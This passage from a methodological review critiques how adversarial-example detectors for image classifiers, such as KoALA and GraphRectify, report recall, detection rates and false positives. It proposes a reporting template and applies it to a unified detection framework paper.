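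One possible explanation is that the attack can keep increasing the classifier's loss by making the classifier more confident in a wrong label. Extra steps might then go toward a classifier that is already fooled instead of toward evading the detector. GraphRectify's training also gives reason to doubt its resistance to informed attackers. It was trained only on attacks against the classifier, and detectors trained that way usually collapse against informed attackers, as the verifier in *Learning to Verify* did. The designs differ, so this isn't proof, but an easy check would be to try several weightings of fooling the classifier against evading the detector. Until someone does that, GraphRectify's lead over the other versions is better supported than its resistance to informed attackers.

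### One detector with several scores

Li and Shoukry report many numbers for KoALA, including results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255, but their definitions make the numbers hard to compare.

| | KoALA | KoALA+ |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 81% | 97% |
| Detection rate for PGD | 64.28% | 71.26% |

KoALA+ is a stronger version that adds a few activations encoding each class's identity. Recall and detection rate usually mean the same thing, but here recall counts an attacked image as a success if KoALA either flags it or labels it correctly, while the detection rate counts only flagged images. The recall table doesn't name its attack, but its figure for the basic version matches the PGD counts given elsewhere in the paper, so the definitions probably account for most of the gap. Comparing KoALA+'s 97% recall with another detector's true positive rate would therefore overrate KoALA+.

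It is also unclear whether KoALA rejects a few percent of clean images or several times as many. The paper counts a clean image as a false positive if KoALA rejects or mislabels it. Its counts give 260 false positives out of 5,000 clean images, or about 5%, which agrees with the clean accuracy of 94.78% in one table. Other tables give clean accuracies of 85.04% and 74.48% for what seems to be the same version.

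Li and Shoukry's comparison includes detection rates for two older detectors, feature squeezing and MagNet, but not their thresholds or false positive rates. Feature squeezing caught 100% of PGD images, 5% of FGSM images and 14% of CW images, while MagNet caught 0%, 55% and 72%. All six rates are whole percentages, as they would be in a test on 100 images, so the sample may have been small. The paper illustrates an attack on both of KoALA's distances at once but doesn't say whether the PGD in its tables is that attack, so it is unclear whether the tested attacks took KoALA into account.

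A paper can avoid most of this confusion with a few definitions. Yun and colleagues set a good example for handling the threshold by using separate calibration and test images.

### A reporting template

The template below adds the number of test images and the extra running time to the published advice. Running time is easy to measure and can matter in practice. KoALA, for example, raised the time for a batch of 128 images on ResNet-18 from 0.27 to 0.32 seconds. Li and Shoukry call this increase of almost a fifth negligible. The right-hand column fills in the template using the section on adversarial examples in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*.

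| Entry | The unified framework |
|---|---|
| Victim classifiers | Mainly ResNet and DenseNet models |
| Accuracy on clean images | **Missing** |
| Datasets | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet |
| Number of clean and adversarial test images | **Missing** |
| Attacks | FGSM, BIM, CW, DeepFool; Diff-PGD on ImageNet |
| Norm, budget and number of steps | **Missing**, apart from the L2 norm for CW |
| Success rate of each attack, and treatment of failures | **Missing** |
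| Attacks used to train the detector | **Missing** |
| How the threshold was chosen | A classifier trained on the scores, with no target FPR |
| Detection rate and FPR at that threshold | Given, as recall and specificity |
| Detection rate at 1% and 5% FPR | **Missing** |
| AUROC | Given |
| Worst result over all attacks on each image | **Missing** |
| Attack on classifier and detector together | **Missing** |
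| Robust accuracy with detection | **Missing** |
| Number of runs and spread of results | **Missing** |
| Extra running time | **Missing** |
| Code | Released |

The paper also covers machine-written text, watermarks and hallucinations, so it has less room for adversarial examples than a specialized paper would. Some of the missing settings may be in the released code, but readers shouldn't have to search through it to learn how large a perturbation was.

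Most of the gaps would take little work to fill. A paper could state the budgets, the clean accuracy and the number of images in a line each. It could compute the detection rates at 1% and 5% FPR from the same scores as the AUROC, and the worst case over attacks from the scores for each image. CW and DeepFool have no fixed budget, but reporting their average perturbation size would serve a similar purpose.

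The attack on the detector would take a lot of work, but it is the entry most likely to change a reader's opinion, because attackers who knew how the detectors worked have beaten others based on distance from class averages.
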